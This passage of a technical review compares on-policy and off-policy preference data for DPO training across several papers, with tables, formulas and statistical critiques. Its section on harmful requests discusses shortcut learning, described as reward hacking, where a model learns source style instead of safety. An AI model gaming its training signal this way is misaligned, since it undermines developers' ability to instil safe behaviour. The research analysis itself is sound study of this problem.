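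The second round is harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues conclude that quality matters more by then, because Llama-3's better responses improved Zephyr more than UltraFeedback's did. But Zephyr had already trained on UltraFeedback in the previous round, and we would expect training on the same dataset again to help less, whatever stage the model had reached. The Llama-3 responses were both better and new to Zephyr. A comparison between two new datasets, one diverse and one of high quality, would have been more informative.

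Quality also doesn't explain why Zephyr gained even more from its own responses. Before the second round, Zephyr had an LC win rate of 20.8%, below Llama-3's 24.6%, so its responses were probably a little worse. The extra 4 points may come from learning from text that it would write itself. The raw win rates of the two models were almost identical, at 36.9% and 37.0%, so this advantage appears only after correcting for length.

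The measurement of diversity is weaker than the measurement of quality. Sun and colleagues define the diversity of a dataset as the average difference between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses:

$$\mathrm{Div} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_c^i \mid x^i) - \log\pi_\theta(y_r^i \mid x^i)\big)$$

Differences in opposite directions cancel in this average. A pair with a difference of +40 and another with −40 would give a diversity of zero, the same as two pairs of identical responses. The researchers looked at how much the value fluctuated during training, which reduces this problem. It fluctuated widely on UltraFeedback and stayed close to zero on Llama-3's pairs.

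Even so, two responses can differ in log-probability simply because one is longer, and two responses with opposite advice can have the same probability, so this difference doesn't reliably measure how much their content differs. Paired responses from different models are also likely to differ more in quality, which may help training regardless of how varied they are. The control therefore shows that something about UltraFeedback's mixed pool helped Zephyr, but not that it was diversity.

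### A test for choosing the data

If the best data depend on the model, a developer would like to know which kind to use before paying for training. Sun and colleagues propose a boundary measurement algorithm that needs no training at all:

1. For each prompt, take two responses from the current model and two stored responses.
2. Have the preference model compare each of the model's own responses with each stored one, which makes four comparisons.
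3. Add up the wins over all prompts.
4. If the stored responses win more often, treat the model as being in the injection stage and use off-policy data. Otherwise, use on-policy data.

Take the prompt about emailing a professor over a late assignment. Suppose the comparisons come out like this:

| | Stored response 1: apology, explanation and new date | Stored response 2: apology and new date |
|---|---|---|
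| Own response 1: apology and explanation | Stored response wins | Own response wins |
| Own response 2: "I was busy" | Stored response wins | Stored response wins |

The model's own responses win one of four comparisons, a share of 0.25. If the share over all prompts were also 0.25, the algorithm would recommend using stored responses for the next round.

The caption of the results table defines the score as the share of wins for the stored responses, which contradicts the algorithm. The reported scores before training were 0.62 for Llama-3, 0.40 for Zephyr and 0.23 for Phi-2. Under the caption's definition, Llama-3 would usually have lost to the stored responses and Phi-2 would usually have beaten them, so the scores make sense only as the share won by the model's own responses.

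Counting wins sounds like a crude way to detect a stage of training, but Sun and colleagues derive it from a more general argument. They define an ideal source of text, $\pi_G$, through the judge's preferences $P^*$:

$$P^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\log\pi_G(y_1 \mid x) - \log\pi_G(y_2 \mid x)\big)$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, this makes the probability of a response under $\pi_G$ proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$. They argue that a finite dataset works best if its responses resemble samples from $\pi_G$, so the developer should choose between the current model and the pool that the stored data came from, whichever is closer to $\pi_G$.

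Nobody can compute that distance directly, so Sun and colleagues instead use preference consistency, which is how often a source gives the higher probability to the response that the judge prefers. A model almost always gives its own response a higher probability than a stored one. On 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts, the models in the main experiment did so in 84% to 97% of comparisons. Sun and colleagues assume that the stored data's source would likewise give the stored response the higher probability. Each source is then consistent with the judge whenever its own response wins, so the two sources can be compared by counting wins.

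Sun and colleagues go too far when they treat perfect consistency as sufficient for two preference distributions to be identical. Two sources can put every pair in the same order with very different probabilities. For example, if the judge prefers a response 60% of the time and the model's probabilities imply 99%, the two still count as consistent.

The algorithm also doesn't fully match the hypothesis it supports, because its final count compares only the quality of the responses, as judged by PairRM, and not their diversity. A low score indicates that the model's own responses are worse than the stored ones, but it would be just as low if the stored responses were excellent and all alike.

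### How often does the test get it right?

Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, after first fine-tuning both models on a set of example conversations. With the three original models, this gives 15 checkpoints at which they measured the score and then tried both kinds of data. The table gives the score at each checkpoint and the kind of data that did better in the next round:

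| Model | Before training | After an off-policy round | After an on-policy round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.62, on-policy | 0.66, on-policy | 0.69, on-policy |
| Zephyr-7B | 0.40, off-policy | 0.66, on-policy | 0.58, off-policy |
| Phi-2 | 0.23, off-policy | 0.25, off-policy | 0.23, off-policy |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.35, off-policy | 0.47, off-policy | 0.38, off-policy |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.22, off-policy | 0.26, off-policy | 0.24, off-policy |

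The score picked the better data at 14 of the 15 checkpoints, but always using on-policy data for Llama-3 and off-policy data for every other model would have been right just as often. Zephyr was the only model for which the better type of data changed during training, so nearly all the evidence for a transition between stages comes from one model.

Zephyr is also the exception. Its score of 0.58 after one on-policy round suggested using more on-policy data, but it gained 8.5 points from stored responses and only 5.5 from its own. This may be because PairRM supplied both the training labels and the score. The on-policy round raised Zephyr's share of wins under PairRM from 40% to 58%, but its LC win rate, with GPT-4 as judge, was still only 13.7%. Zephyr's PairRM results may therefore have improved faster than its answers did. Zephyr may also have still had a lot to learn from the UltraFeedback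 responses, because it hadn't yet trained on them. A developer who uses the test should probably score the responses with a different judge from the one that labels the training data.

The results for the weaker models point in the same direction, but they are small. Phi-2 gained 0.16 points from off-policy data in the first round, or about one of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. For 805 simple wins and losses, the standard error at a 5% win rate would be about 0.8 points. Pythia got slightly worse with either kind of data in the first round and never reached an LC win rate of 3%. Qwen did somewhat better, rising from 5.4% to 7.2% and then 9.3% over two off-policy rounds. (The paper lists the second gain as 3.9 points, but that is the total gain over the untrained model; the second round added 2.0 points.) Off-policy data did better than on-policy data at all nine checkpoints of these three models,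 which would be surprising if the differences were only noise, although the checkpoints aren't independent.

The weaker models did relatively better with off-policy data, but Zephyr, which started between Llama-3 and the others, gained the most from it. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026), which studies how small models can learn from a larger model's reasoning, offers a possible explanation. It hypothesizes that DPO may fail if the model gives the chosen responses a very low probability, because preference learning can stall before the model learns to usefully distinguish them from the rejected ones. A short period of supervised training on good responses before DPO might help by making them more likely.

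This remedy would not suit every model. *Olmo 3* reports that the SFT model for its Think version scored lower on every benchmark after further supervised training on the chosen responses from the DPO dataset, while DPO on the same pairs raised performance. That model had already had extensive supervised training on reasoning, so it probably needed a warm start less than Phi-2 or Pythia would.

### Was it the amount of training?

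The experiment doesn't isolate how much training a model has had. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Zephyr come from different companies and differ in both pretraining data and post-training. Size alone doesn't explain the results, since Pythia is almost as large as Zephyr and behaved very differently. All five models are also small by current standards. The cleanest comparison would take several checkpoints of one model, from light supervised training to full post-training, and give each the same choice of data. Zephyr's two rounds come closest to this.

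The age of the dataset matters too, because Llama-3 already beat most of UltraFeedback's responses before training (boundary score 0.62). Its small gain from off-policy data may reflect the weakness of those responses more than a general pattern among models with full post-training. A newer dataset with responses from stronger models might have helped Llama-3 more, and would have lowered its boundary score.

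Part of Zephyr's gain may also come from its answers getting longer. They initially averaged 824 characters, compared with 1,924 for Llama-3. An off-policy round raised Zephyr's average to 1,903 characters, while an on-policy round raised it only to 1,278. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the prompt asks for a word to complete the sentence "She was wearing a ____ dress." The original Zephyr answered "Red". After two off-policy rounds, it listed ten options with a note on each. After an off-policy round followed by an on-policy one, it wrote example sentences and offered further help.

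A model that writes only short answers can't easily learn from its own samples that the judge prefers fuller ones, which fits the coverage argument well. But "preference injection" may be a simpler process than the name suggests. Zephyr's gain remained after the correction for length, but the judge may also reward other habits of a chat assistant.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the pattern depends on DPO by repeating the main experiment with SLiC-HF, an older preference-learning method with this loss:

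$$\max\Big(0,\; \delta - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}\Big) - \lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x)$$

The first term trains the policy until the log-probability of the chosen response exceeds that of the rejected one by a fixed margin $\delta$. The second is the ordinary supervised loss on a target response $y_t$. Unlike DPO's loss, this one doesn't compare the policy with a reference model.

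Most of the results resembled those for DPO, with one exception. When Llama-3 trained on stored responses and then on its own, its LC win rate fell by 16.2 points in the second round, to about half its value before any training. (The paper lists a fall of 11.9 points, again measured from the untrained model.) With DPO, the same order raised Llama-3's win rate to 40.6%. Sun and colleagues suggest that the difference between the two losses caused the drop, but they did not test this. Training on off-policy data first and on-policy data second is therefore not safe for every method.

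### Evidence from other models

*InCo-DPO* (2025) reports a similar split. A lightly fine-tuned Mistral model gained more from a much stronger model's responses, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it gained more from their own. Zephyr is also a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, so this is not quite independent confirmation.

*Olmo 3* provides better evidence that an off-policy stage can prepare a model for on-policy training. Ai2 ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the 7-billion-parameter Think model from two checkpoints, the SFT checkpoint and one that had also been trained with DPO on pairs from two Qwen models. Both improved, but the DPO checkpoint finished with better overall results. According to Ai2, this kind of reinforcement learning may mostly teach a model to solve on the first attempt problems it could already solve in several. If so, off-policy training can help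 by widening the range of problems that the model solves at least occasionally.

Those pairs came from only two models, so an off-policy stage can be useful without a diverse pool. But Ai2 compared that stage with no DPO stage, so DPO on the model's own responses might have prepared the model just as well.

*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference learning across languages, found much less benefit from a single outside source. EuroLLM-9B was trained on responses from the smaller model aya-3B, with everything else unchanged. The gain over the original model was at most 1.7 points and often close to zero or slightly negative, whereas training on EuroLLM's own responses had won in 10 of 14 settings. *CroCo* attributes the difference to which model wrote the responses, not to their quality. The experiment doesn't establish this, because a model a third of the size may well have written worse responses.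 The data also lacked the mixture of sources that seems to have helped Zephyr, so the result doesn't contradict Sun and colleagues.

The test of half-on-policy pairs in *Tulu 3* looks more like a counterexample. Like Zephyr, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu model had been through only supervised fine-tuning, yet it did better when the data included its own responses than when other models wrote every response. But its base model was newer and stronger than Zephyr's, and it would probably have had a higher boundary score. The half-on-policy pairs also let it learn from its own and outside responses in the same round, which Sun and colleagues did not try with Zephyr.

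## Which tasks gain from off-policy data, and which lose?

Most of the comparisons so far use a single average, such as the LC win rate over all of AlpacaEval's prompts, which can hide opposite effects on different tasks. If training on other models' responses made a policy better at writing stories, and training on its own responses made it better at mathematics, the two kinds of data could look equally good overall. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) tests for such differences by comparing the two kinds of data separately on different types of prompt.

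### Mathematics, coding and open-ended requests

Li and Khashabi expected on-policy data to help mainly on questions with a right answer. In an earlier comparison, PPO had gained most on grade-school mathematics and scored about the same as DPO on general tasks. Tang and colleagues' online training also had its smallest lead on Chatbot Arena, where people ask all sorts of questions. But PPO and DPO are different algorithms, which could explain the first result. Li and Khashabi used DPO throughout and changed only the responses.

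They trained two models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had been through Meta's full post-training, and the Tülu 3 8B SFT model. For off-policy data, they used two stored responses to each of about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. For on-policy data, each model answered the same prompts itself. A large reward model from Skywork labeled both kinds of pairs. They then had GPT-4o-mini sort AlpacaEval's 805 prompts into 16 categories, and compared LC win rates in four of them. These are the results for the Llama model:

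| Kind of prompt | On-policy win rate minus off-policy win rate |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | +5.7 points |
| Coding | +7.0 points |
| Creative writing | −2.9 points |
| Personal recommendations | −3.3 points |

One plausible reason is that correct solutions to a mathematics problem don't differ much in substance. Another model's solution may add little except different wording, while the policy's own attempts contain the errors that training needs to correct. A request for a story, however, has many good answers, and the policy's own samples may include only a few of them.

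Answer length doesn't seem to explain why on-policy training helps more with mathematics and coding. Those prompts may get longer answers, but Li and Khashabi found that the on-policy model's win rate did not rise with answer length.

The categories are small, though, with about 50 prompts on average. For simple wins and losses, a win rate of 28% on 50 prompts has a standard error of about 6 points. The differences are somewhat more reliable than this suggests because both models answered the same prompts, and the four categories may be larger than average. Even so, the gaps of about 3 points on creative writing and recommendations could easily be chance. They also roughly fit Li and Khashabi's original prediction that the source would make little difference on open-ended tasks.

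Another weakness of the mathematics result is that it measures how often a judge preferred the model's answer rather than how often the answer was correct. None of the eight other benchmarks in the paper is a dedicated test of mathematics or coding. *3D-Properties* (2024) provides earlier evidence from MATH, a dataset of competition problems. The policy wrote eight solutions to each training problem, and the researchers then tried DPO with different combinations of on-policy and off-policy responses. Training was most stable and performance was best when the policy had written both the chosen and the rejected solution.

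Preference pairs from a pool of models can still improve a model's mathematics. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) trained a small OLMo 2 model on judged pairs of this kind. Its accuracy rose by 6.3 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, but by only 0.6 points on the harder Math500. *Tulu 3* reports that adding preference data for following precise instructions improved that skill, while adding data for mathematics and coding improved neither and slightly lowered the average score.

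### Training on both kinds of data

If the two sources help with different tasks, a developer might do better by using both. Li and Khashabi's method, SimpleMix, takes half its training responses from the stored dataset and half from the SFT model, then applies ordinary DPO. They compared it with training on either source alone and with two more complicated methods: Song and colleagues' HyPO, and DPO-Mix-P, which samples from blends of the current and starting models. They used the same number of training pairs for every method.

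They ran the comparison on UltraFeedback and on HelpSteer2, a dataset with responses from NVIDIA's models, Mixtral and human annotators. The table gives LC win rates:

| Method | Tülu, UltraFeedback | Tülu, HelpSteer2 | Llama, UltraFeedback | Llama, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference learning | 8.5% | 8.5% | 24.4% | 24.4% |
| Off-policy DPO | 14.2% | 14.7% | 27.9% | 24.8% |
| On-policy DPO | 15.2% | 15.3% | 27.3% | 25.1% |
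| HyPO | 18.1% | 18.2% | 27.9% | 27.2% |
| DPO-Mix-P | 17.3% | 17.8% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| SimpleMix | 20.6% | 21.1% | 29.4% | 29.1% |

SimpleMix scored highest in all four columns, and on-policy and off-policy DPO were within a point of each other in each. The paper's abstract lists SimpleMix's average gain over the two single sources as 6.03 points, but that figure matches only the Tülu results. SimpleMix beat the mean of on-policy and off-policy DPO by 5.9 and 6.1 points for Tülu. For Llama, it did so by 1.8 points on UltraFeedback and 4.2 on HelpSteer2, an average of 3.0. The reported lead of 3.05 points over HyPO and DPO-Mix-P also comes from Tülu alone, and the lead for Llama is about 1.8.

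The smallest of these gains may be noise. On UltraFeedback, SimpleMix beat off-policy DPO by 1.5 points for Llama, which is about one standard error for 805 comparisons scored as wins or losses. The gains for Tülu are much larger, and the consistency across both datasets is encouraging.

SimpleMix also had the highest average on the eight other benchmarks in every column, 0.35 to 1.01 points above the next best method. The largest contrast with single-source training was on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects. When the Tülu model trained on UltraFeedback prompts, its MMLU score fell from 63.7 to about 58.7 with either source alone, but was 63.6 with the mixture. It isn't clear why two such different sources would each lower the score alone but not when mixed.

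These near-ties are hard to reconcile with Sun and colleagues' results, where Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained three times as much from its own responses as from stored ones. Their lightly trained Zephyr did much better with stored responses, whereas the Tülu SFT model did about equally well with either. The experiments used different models, reward models and training settings. Li and Khashabi used one learning rate and one value of $\beta$ for all their runs and warn that better settings might have changed the gap between the two sources.

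Li and Khashabi also varied the proportion of on-policy data while keeping the total fixed. An equal mix of on-policy and off-policy data gave the highest LC win rate for both models. Earlier work on reinforcement learning outside language models had also found that an equal mix generally works best and is the most stable, but their error bars showed no clear pattern in stability.

The Tülu team's test of half-on-policy pairs also included a mixture of those pairs with fully off-policy ones, so that every model, including the SFT model, contributed equally. But the test had no fully on-policy data, because another model wrote one of the two responses even in the pairs the team called strictly on-policy. The test therefore can't show whether a mixture is better than fully on-policy data.

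### Getting variety from one model

Other models might be useful mainly because their responses differ more from each other than two samples from one model do. If so, making the policy's own samples more varied might give the same benefit. Li and Khashabi tried two ways of doing this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The first was to raise the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. The second was to ask the model for another response that differed from its earlier ones in tone, formality, strategy or some other way. Either way, the model wrote four responses to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best and worst for DPO.

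| Training data | LC win rate | Average of eight benchmarks | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 60.9 | – |
| Own responses, temperature 1 | 26.9% | 60.2 | −9.4 |
| Own responses, temperature 2 | 26.8% | 59.4 | −10.6 |
| Own responses, temperature 3 | 26.2% | 58.8 | −10.8 |
| Own responses, asked to be different | 21.4% | 58.3 | −10.8 |
| SimpleMix | 29.4% | 63.1 | −3.4 |

Asking for different responses left the model worse on both measures than before DPO. Higher temperatures raised the LC win rate a little but lowered the benchmark average. Li and Khashabi conclude that the extra variety lowered quality, which made the data less useful.

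The rewards support only part of this explanation. The responses at temperature 3 and those from the special instruction had almost the same average reward, but training on the instructed responses gave an LC win rate nearly 5 points lower, so something other than average quality must have made them less useful. SimpleMix's data also had a much higher average reward than any of the alternatives, so this test can't separate the effect of variety from that of better answers.

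By contrast, instructing a Llama model to give varied responses worked very well in Zhang, Milli and colleagues' experiment. Their instruction asked for responses with different values, and their judge then chose according to one of those values, so the labels measured the variety that the instruction added. A change from a formal to a casual tone may have little effect on the score from a reward model that measures general quality.

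### Which stored responses to keep

UltraFeedback's pool includes weak models, so Li and Khashabi also tested whether it helps to drop some of the stored pairs. They ranked all the pairs by each of four measures:

- quality, the total reward of the two responses
- closeness to the policy, the total log-probability that the SFT model gives them
- contrast, the difference between their rewards
- dissimilarity, how far apart their embeddings are

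They then trained Llama on the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% by each measure. Selecting for quality gave the best LC win rate at every size except 50%. Combining the best 40% of stored pairs by quality with an equal amount of on-policy data gave better results than SimpleMix without filtering.

It is a little surprising that closeness to the policy did not come first, given how much harm mismatch can do. But this measure sums log-probabilities over all tokens in a response, so it favors short responses as well as those typical of the policy. A per-token average might have ranked the pairs quite differently. The same reward model also chose the high-quality pairs and labeled the training data, although a different model judged the final answers.

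### Harmful requests

The largest reported differences between sources come from safety training. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They first fine-tuned every model on 50,000 examples from UltraFeedback and 50,000 from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset with responses from three versions of the Alpaca model. They then built preference pairs for 10,000 SafeRLHF prompts in seven ways and used them to train the models with DPO.

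The safety test gave each trained model 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench test set. GPT-4o scored every answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. The paper also used an older keyword measure, which counts an answer as harmful unless it contains a stock refusal phrase. The table gives the share of harmful answers, with averages over the six models calculated from the paper's full results.

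| How the pairs were built | Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o | Six models, GPT-4o | Six models, keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen response over the model's own | 64% | 57% | 86% |
| Larger model's response over the model's own | 50% | 55% | 85% |
| GPT-4o's response over the model's own | 56% | 54% | 77% |
| Best and worst from the six models | 26% | 28% | 63% |
| SafeRLHF's original human-labeled pairs | 27% | 26% | 74% |
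| Best and worst from a pool of 11 models | 30% | 22% | 36% |
| Best and worst of the model's own responses | 16% | 14% | 54% |

A reward model picked the best and worst responses in the rows that mention them. Training each model on pairs it had written itself gave the safest result for all six models, as judged by GPT-4o. Using GPT-4o's response as the chosen one led to more than three times as many harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10,000 prompts from HH-RLHF and again found self-written pairs the safest.

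With only 100 requests, some of these differences are uncertain. The gap between 16% and 56% is far too large to be chance. The gap between 16% and 30% is about 2.4 standard errors if we treat the two sets of answers as independent. For Qwen2-7B, self-written pairs gave 27% and the pool of 11 models gave 30%, a difference that could easily be chance. But self-written pairs did better than that pool on all six models, so they probably have a small advantage if GPT-4o's scores are accurate.

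By the keyword measure, however, the pool of 11 models gave safer results than self-written pairs for five of the six models, and tied for Llama-3.1-8B. When Mistral-7B-v0.3 was trained on self-written pairs, 68% of its answers were harmful by keywords but only 3% by GPT-4o's scores. GPT-4o's scores are more believable here, because many of the answers were probably refusals in unusual words that a keyword list can't recognize. Still, the ranking of the two best approaches depends on the measure, while the three fixed pairings were much worse than either by both measures.

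The table has no scores from before DPO, so we can't tell how much DPO changed each model's safety. A model with 56% harmful answers might have become less safe, or it might have failed to improve.

### Was only safety affected?

Wang and colleagues describe the problem as specific to safety. In separate runs with UltraFeedback prompts, they tested the models on five general benchmarks, and the choice of data made little difference. Each model's average varied by no more than two points across the data types. The abstract says that data from several models improve general performance, but the paper's results show no such improvement.

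Scores on some individual benchmarks changed more than these averages. Mistral-7B-v0.3 scored 50% on TruthfulQA when trained to prefer GPT-4o's responses over its own, compared with 39% when trained on self-written pairs, but its MMLU score was 37% instead of 43%. All five benchmarks can use multiple-choice questions, so their scores may not reflect changes in the answers the model writes.

Curci and colleagues found that similar data can harm other abilities. They took a preference dataset made for OLMo 2, with responses from many models and labels from a judge, and made a second version in which Qwen3-4B wrote every chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one, as in delta learning. They then trained six small models on each version. All six improved on average with the original dataset, but with the new one, three got worse and the other three either barely changed or improved much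 less.

Other pairs of models from the Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families gave similar results. For the small OLMo 2 model that the original dataset was designed for, the average changes were:

| Benchmark | Judged pool of models | Average over fixed pairs of models |
|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | +7.8 points | −0.3 points |
| TruthfulQA | +4.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Math500 | +0.6 points | −1.1 points |
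| GSM8K | +6.3 points | +0.5 points |

Preference pairs can therefore hurt performance on general tasks too when the chosen responses all come from one source and the rejected responses all come from another. These results also make it less likely that off-policy responses as such caused the poor safety results in *More is Less*.

The clearest evidence that distance from the policy is not the main problem for safety comes from a comparison by Wang and colleagues. SafeRLHF's original pairs are entirely off-policy, because neither response came from the model in training. Keeping the chosen responses but replacing the rejected ones with the model's own brings the data closer to the policy, yet it raised the share of harmful answers for every model, from 27% to 64% for Llama-3.1-8B.

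### When the source gives away the label

Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results to what they call reward hacking. If the chosen and rejected responses come from different sources, a model can lower the training loss by learning how the sources differ in style, without learning much about safety.

When GPT-4o had written the chosen responses, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, whereas with pairs written by the model being trained it fell slowly throughout training. The weight on a pair in the DPO gradient is $1 - e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the loss for that pair, so the weight is only about 0.01 once the loss has fallen to 0.01. If a difference in style has already reduced the loss that far, the model can learn almost nothing more from the pair about what makes a response safe.

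They then trained a linear classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. It represents a response as a list of numbers, multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score. It can detect simple, consistent differences, but not those that depend on complicated reasoning about why an answer is unsafe. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, nearly all of them scored close to 1 and the rejected ones close to 0. With self-written pairs, the scores overlapped much more.

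Across all six models and the different datasets, harmful answers were most common when the classifier separated the two sides almost perfectly, and least common when it separated them moderately well. Wang and colleagues call this middle range a "sweet spot". Safety was also worse than in the middle range when the classifier could hardly separate the two sides, perhaps because the pairs differed too little in safety to learn from, or because some labels contradicted each other. The pattern fits their explanation, but it is only a correlation, and the datasets differ in other ways that could affect safety.

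Their attempts to find the responsible style were unsuccessful. They took the pairs with human-chosen responses and the model's own rejected ones, which had led to 51% harmful answers, and tried three changes:

| Change to the data | Harmful answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| Match the average length of chosen and rejected responses | 49% |
| Remove formatting such as list symbols and speaker labels | 60% |
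| Keep only pairs in which both responses are equally relevant to the prompt | 53% |

None of these changes helped. With 100 requests, the standard error for each result is about 5 points, so the test could have missed a small improvement, but not a solution. The real cue could be a combination of many small habits of wording, or style may not have been the main cause.

Another possible explanation is that many of the labels were wrong. In the three worst rows of the table, the model's own response was always the rejected one, whether or not it was less safe. The models had already had some safety training, so some of those rejected responses must have been good refusals, and training against them would push the model away from refusing. The chosen response in SafeRLHF is also only the better of two, and may comply with a harmful request. Checking the same pairs with a reward model would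 help to separate the effect of bad labels from that of stylistic shortcuts. Wang and colleagues describe such a variant but include no results for it in their safety table.

### How a pool weakens the shortcut

Curci and colleagues worked out how well a single feature of style predicts the label when each side has a fixed source. Suppose that a share $p_c$ of the chosen source's responses has some feature, such as bullet points, and a share $p_r$ of the rejected source's responses has it. For each pair, guess that the response with the feature is the chosen one (or the one without it, if the feature is more common on the rejected side), and guess at random when both or neither have it. The accuracy of this rule is:

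$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r\rvert$$

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, a rule that picks the response with bullet points, and guesses when both or neither have them, correctly picks the larger model's response 75% of the time without any information about quality. A bigger dataset doesn't help, because the new pairs follow the same pattern. The shortcut can also be stronger within one subject than it is overall. If the larger model uses more bullet points for recipes but fewer for mathematics, the two differences may cancel on average, but a model that recognizes the subject can still exploit both.

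Now suppose a judge compares responses from the same two models on quality alone and prefers the larger model's response 60% of the time. The average gap in bullet-point use between chosen and rejected responses falls from 50 to 10 percentage points (0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 50), and the rule is right only 55% of the time. A larger pool of models can shrink the gaps for many features at once, because a model that writes the chosen response in one pair may write the rejected response in the next. The shortcut remains if the judge likes bullet points or if better models use more of them.

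This may also explain why self-written pairs did well in Wang and colleagues' experiment. One model wrote both responses, so $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the same until the reward model chooses between the responses. The 11-model pool also gave fairly safe results, probably because each model's responses could be either chosen or rejected. Curci and colleagues tested only general tasks, so applying their theory to safety is an inference.

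The researchers found strong style cues. Qwen3-4B's response was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs, while in the judged dataset the chosen response was longer in 55%. The two OLMo model pairs had no length bias but still gave poor results, so the researchers looked at formatting. They trained a classifier on 11 style features, such as bold text and heading symbols, in answers to GSM8K problems. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random chosen response higher than a random rejected one, was 83% for one OLMo pair and 100% for another pair of models that they picked as an extreme case.

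To test whether these cues caused the poor results, they built a dataset from the responses of nine models, without a judge. They divided the models into three tiers by benchmark performance and always chose the response from the higher tier. Three of the four models they trained improved more on average than with fixed pairs. Gemma 2 2B, for example, gained 2.0 points instead of 0.8. Mistral-7B did no better than before (0.06 points compared with 0.14). All four models still improved much less than with the judged dataset. Using more varied sources therefore seems to reduce the problem, but using a judge seems to reduce it more, either by breaking the link between source and label or by identifying cases in which the weaker model gave the better answer.

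*Style over Substance* (2026) examines an evaluation in which judges choose between descriptions of people's emotions written by seven systems. A simple classifier based on word frequencies identified which system wrote a description 99.5% of the time. A predictor given only the lengths of the two descriptions and which systems wrote them scored 65.8 at guessing the preferred one, while a trained judge that read the text scored 66.5. The study covers judges, not policies trained with DPO, but a policy could exploit the same information.

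Developers already try to limit some of these cues. According to *Olmo 3*, Ai2 removed chat pairs whose responses differed in length by more than 100 tokens, because delta learning and the GPT judge both favored long responses. For safety data, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes having five open models generate candidates for both sides of each pair. A filter keeps safe responses as candidates for the chosen side and unsafe ones for the rejected side, and the developers then draw one of each at random. They did this for diversity, but it should also make a response's source less informative about its label. The shortcut could return if one of the five models were much safer than the others, because it would write most of the chosen responses.

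### Do models learn safety best from their own responses?

In Razin and colleagues' experiment, DPO on a model's own responses made it refuse unsafe requests less often. The apparent conflict with *More is Less* probably comes from what the preference pairs contained. Most of Razin and colleagues' pairs compared one refusal with another, because their model already refused most of the requests. The models in *More is Less* had received less safety training, and the reward model picked the best and worst of several samples, so more of the pairs probably contained one safe and one unsafe answer. A model's own responses can teach it to refuse only if they include both safe and unsafe answers.

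The Index SLM team's choice of refusals written by the model itself gives some support to Wang and colleagues. According to *Index SLM Technical Report*, the SFT model wrote these refusals under a system message that told it to refuse. But the report's example suggests that they differed from human-written refusals in more than how familiar they were to the model. The human-written refusal of a request for a computer virus is a general apology that would fit any question, while the model's refusal mentions computer viruses and specifies what it won't provide. A model that learns to give the general apology could easily start using it for harmless requests too.

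Two later studies of reasoning models used supervised fine-tuning instead of preference pairs, so they test the broader idea but not the result for DPO. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) told each model that a prompt was harmful and that it should refuse, recorded its reasoning and answer, and discarded any response that a safety filter rejected. The models answered harmless prompts without this instruction. They compared this approach with SafeChain, an existing dataset with the same prompts but responses from a larger model.

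Qwen3-1.7B became safer after training on its own responses than after training on either SafeChain or STAR-1, two external datasets. Its safety score, which averages harmful answers on three tests with needless refusals on a fourth (so lower is better), fell from 35.3 to 17.4 with its own responses and to 25.6 with STAR-1, but rose slightly to 37.6 with SafeChain. Average reasoning accuracy was 64.9% before training, 64.4% after training on its own responses, 60.9% after SafeChain and 65.0% after STAR-1, so outside responses don't always damage reasoning.

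Lee and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect less damage from a model's own responses. Suppose that a safety filter accepts a share $\alpha$ of what the original model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ writes for a prompt, and let $\pi_{\mathrm{safe}}$ be the distribution of those accepted responses. For any other source $q$ that writes only acceptable responses:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -\log\alpha + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{safe}})$$

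The first term is the smallest KL distance the model must move to give only acceptable responses. If the original model gives them 20% of the time, this distance is $-\log 0.2$, or about 1.6. The second term is zero only if $q$ matches the model's own accepted responses, so any other source moves the model further than necessary. The result applies exactly to the harmless prompts. For harmful ones, the instruction to refuse changes which safe responses the model writes, which adds some distance. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller KL distance doesn't guarantee better reasoning.

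In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) had s1.1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, restate outside safety examples in its own words, then trained it on either the original or the restated version. When the examples were short, direct refusals, training on the original version raised the average share of safe answers from 38.3% to 99.5% but cut average reasoning accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%. Training on the restated version raised the share of safe answers to 96.3% and lowered accuracy only to 48.7%.

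In this experiment, the outside data made the model at least as safe but harmed its reasoning. *More is Less* found the opposite pattern, with outside responses worsening safety and hardly changing general scores. The training method may explain the difference. Supervised fine-tuning directly raises the probability of the safe response, so the model can't lower the loss just by distinguishing two sources, but it still has to change a lot to imitate unfamiliar text.

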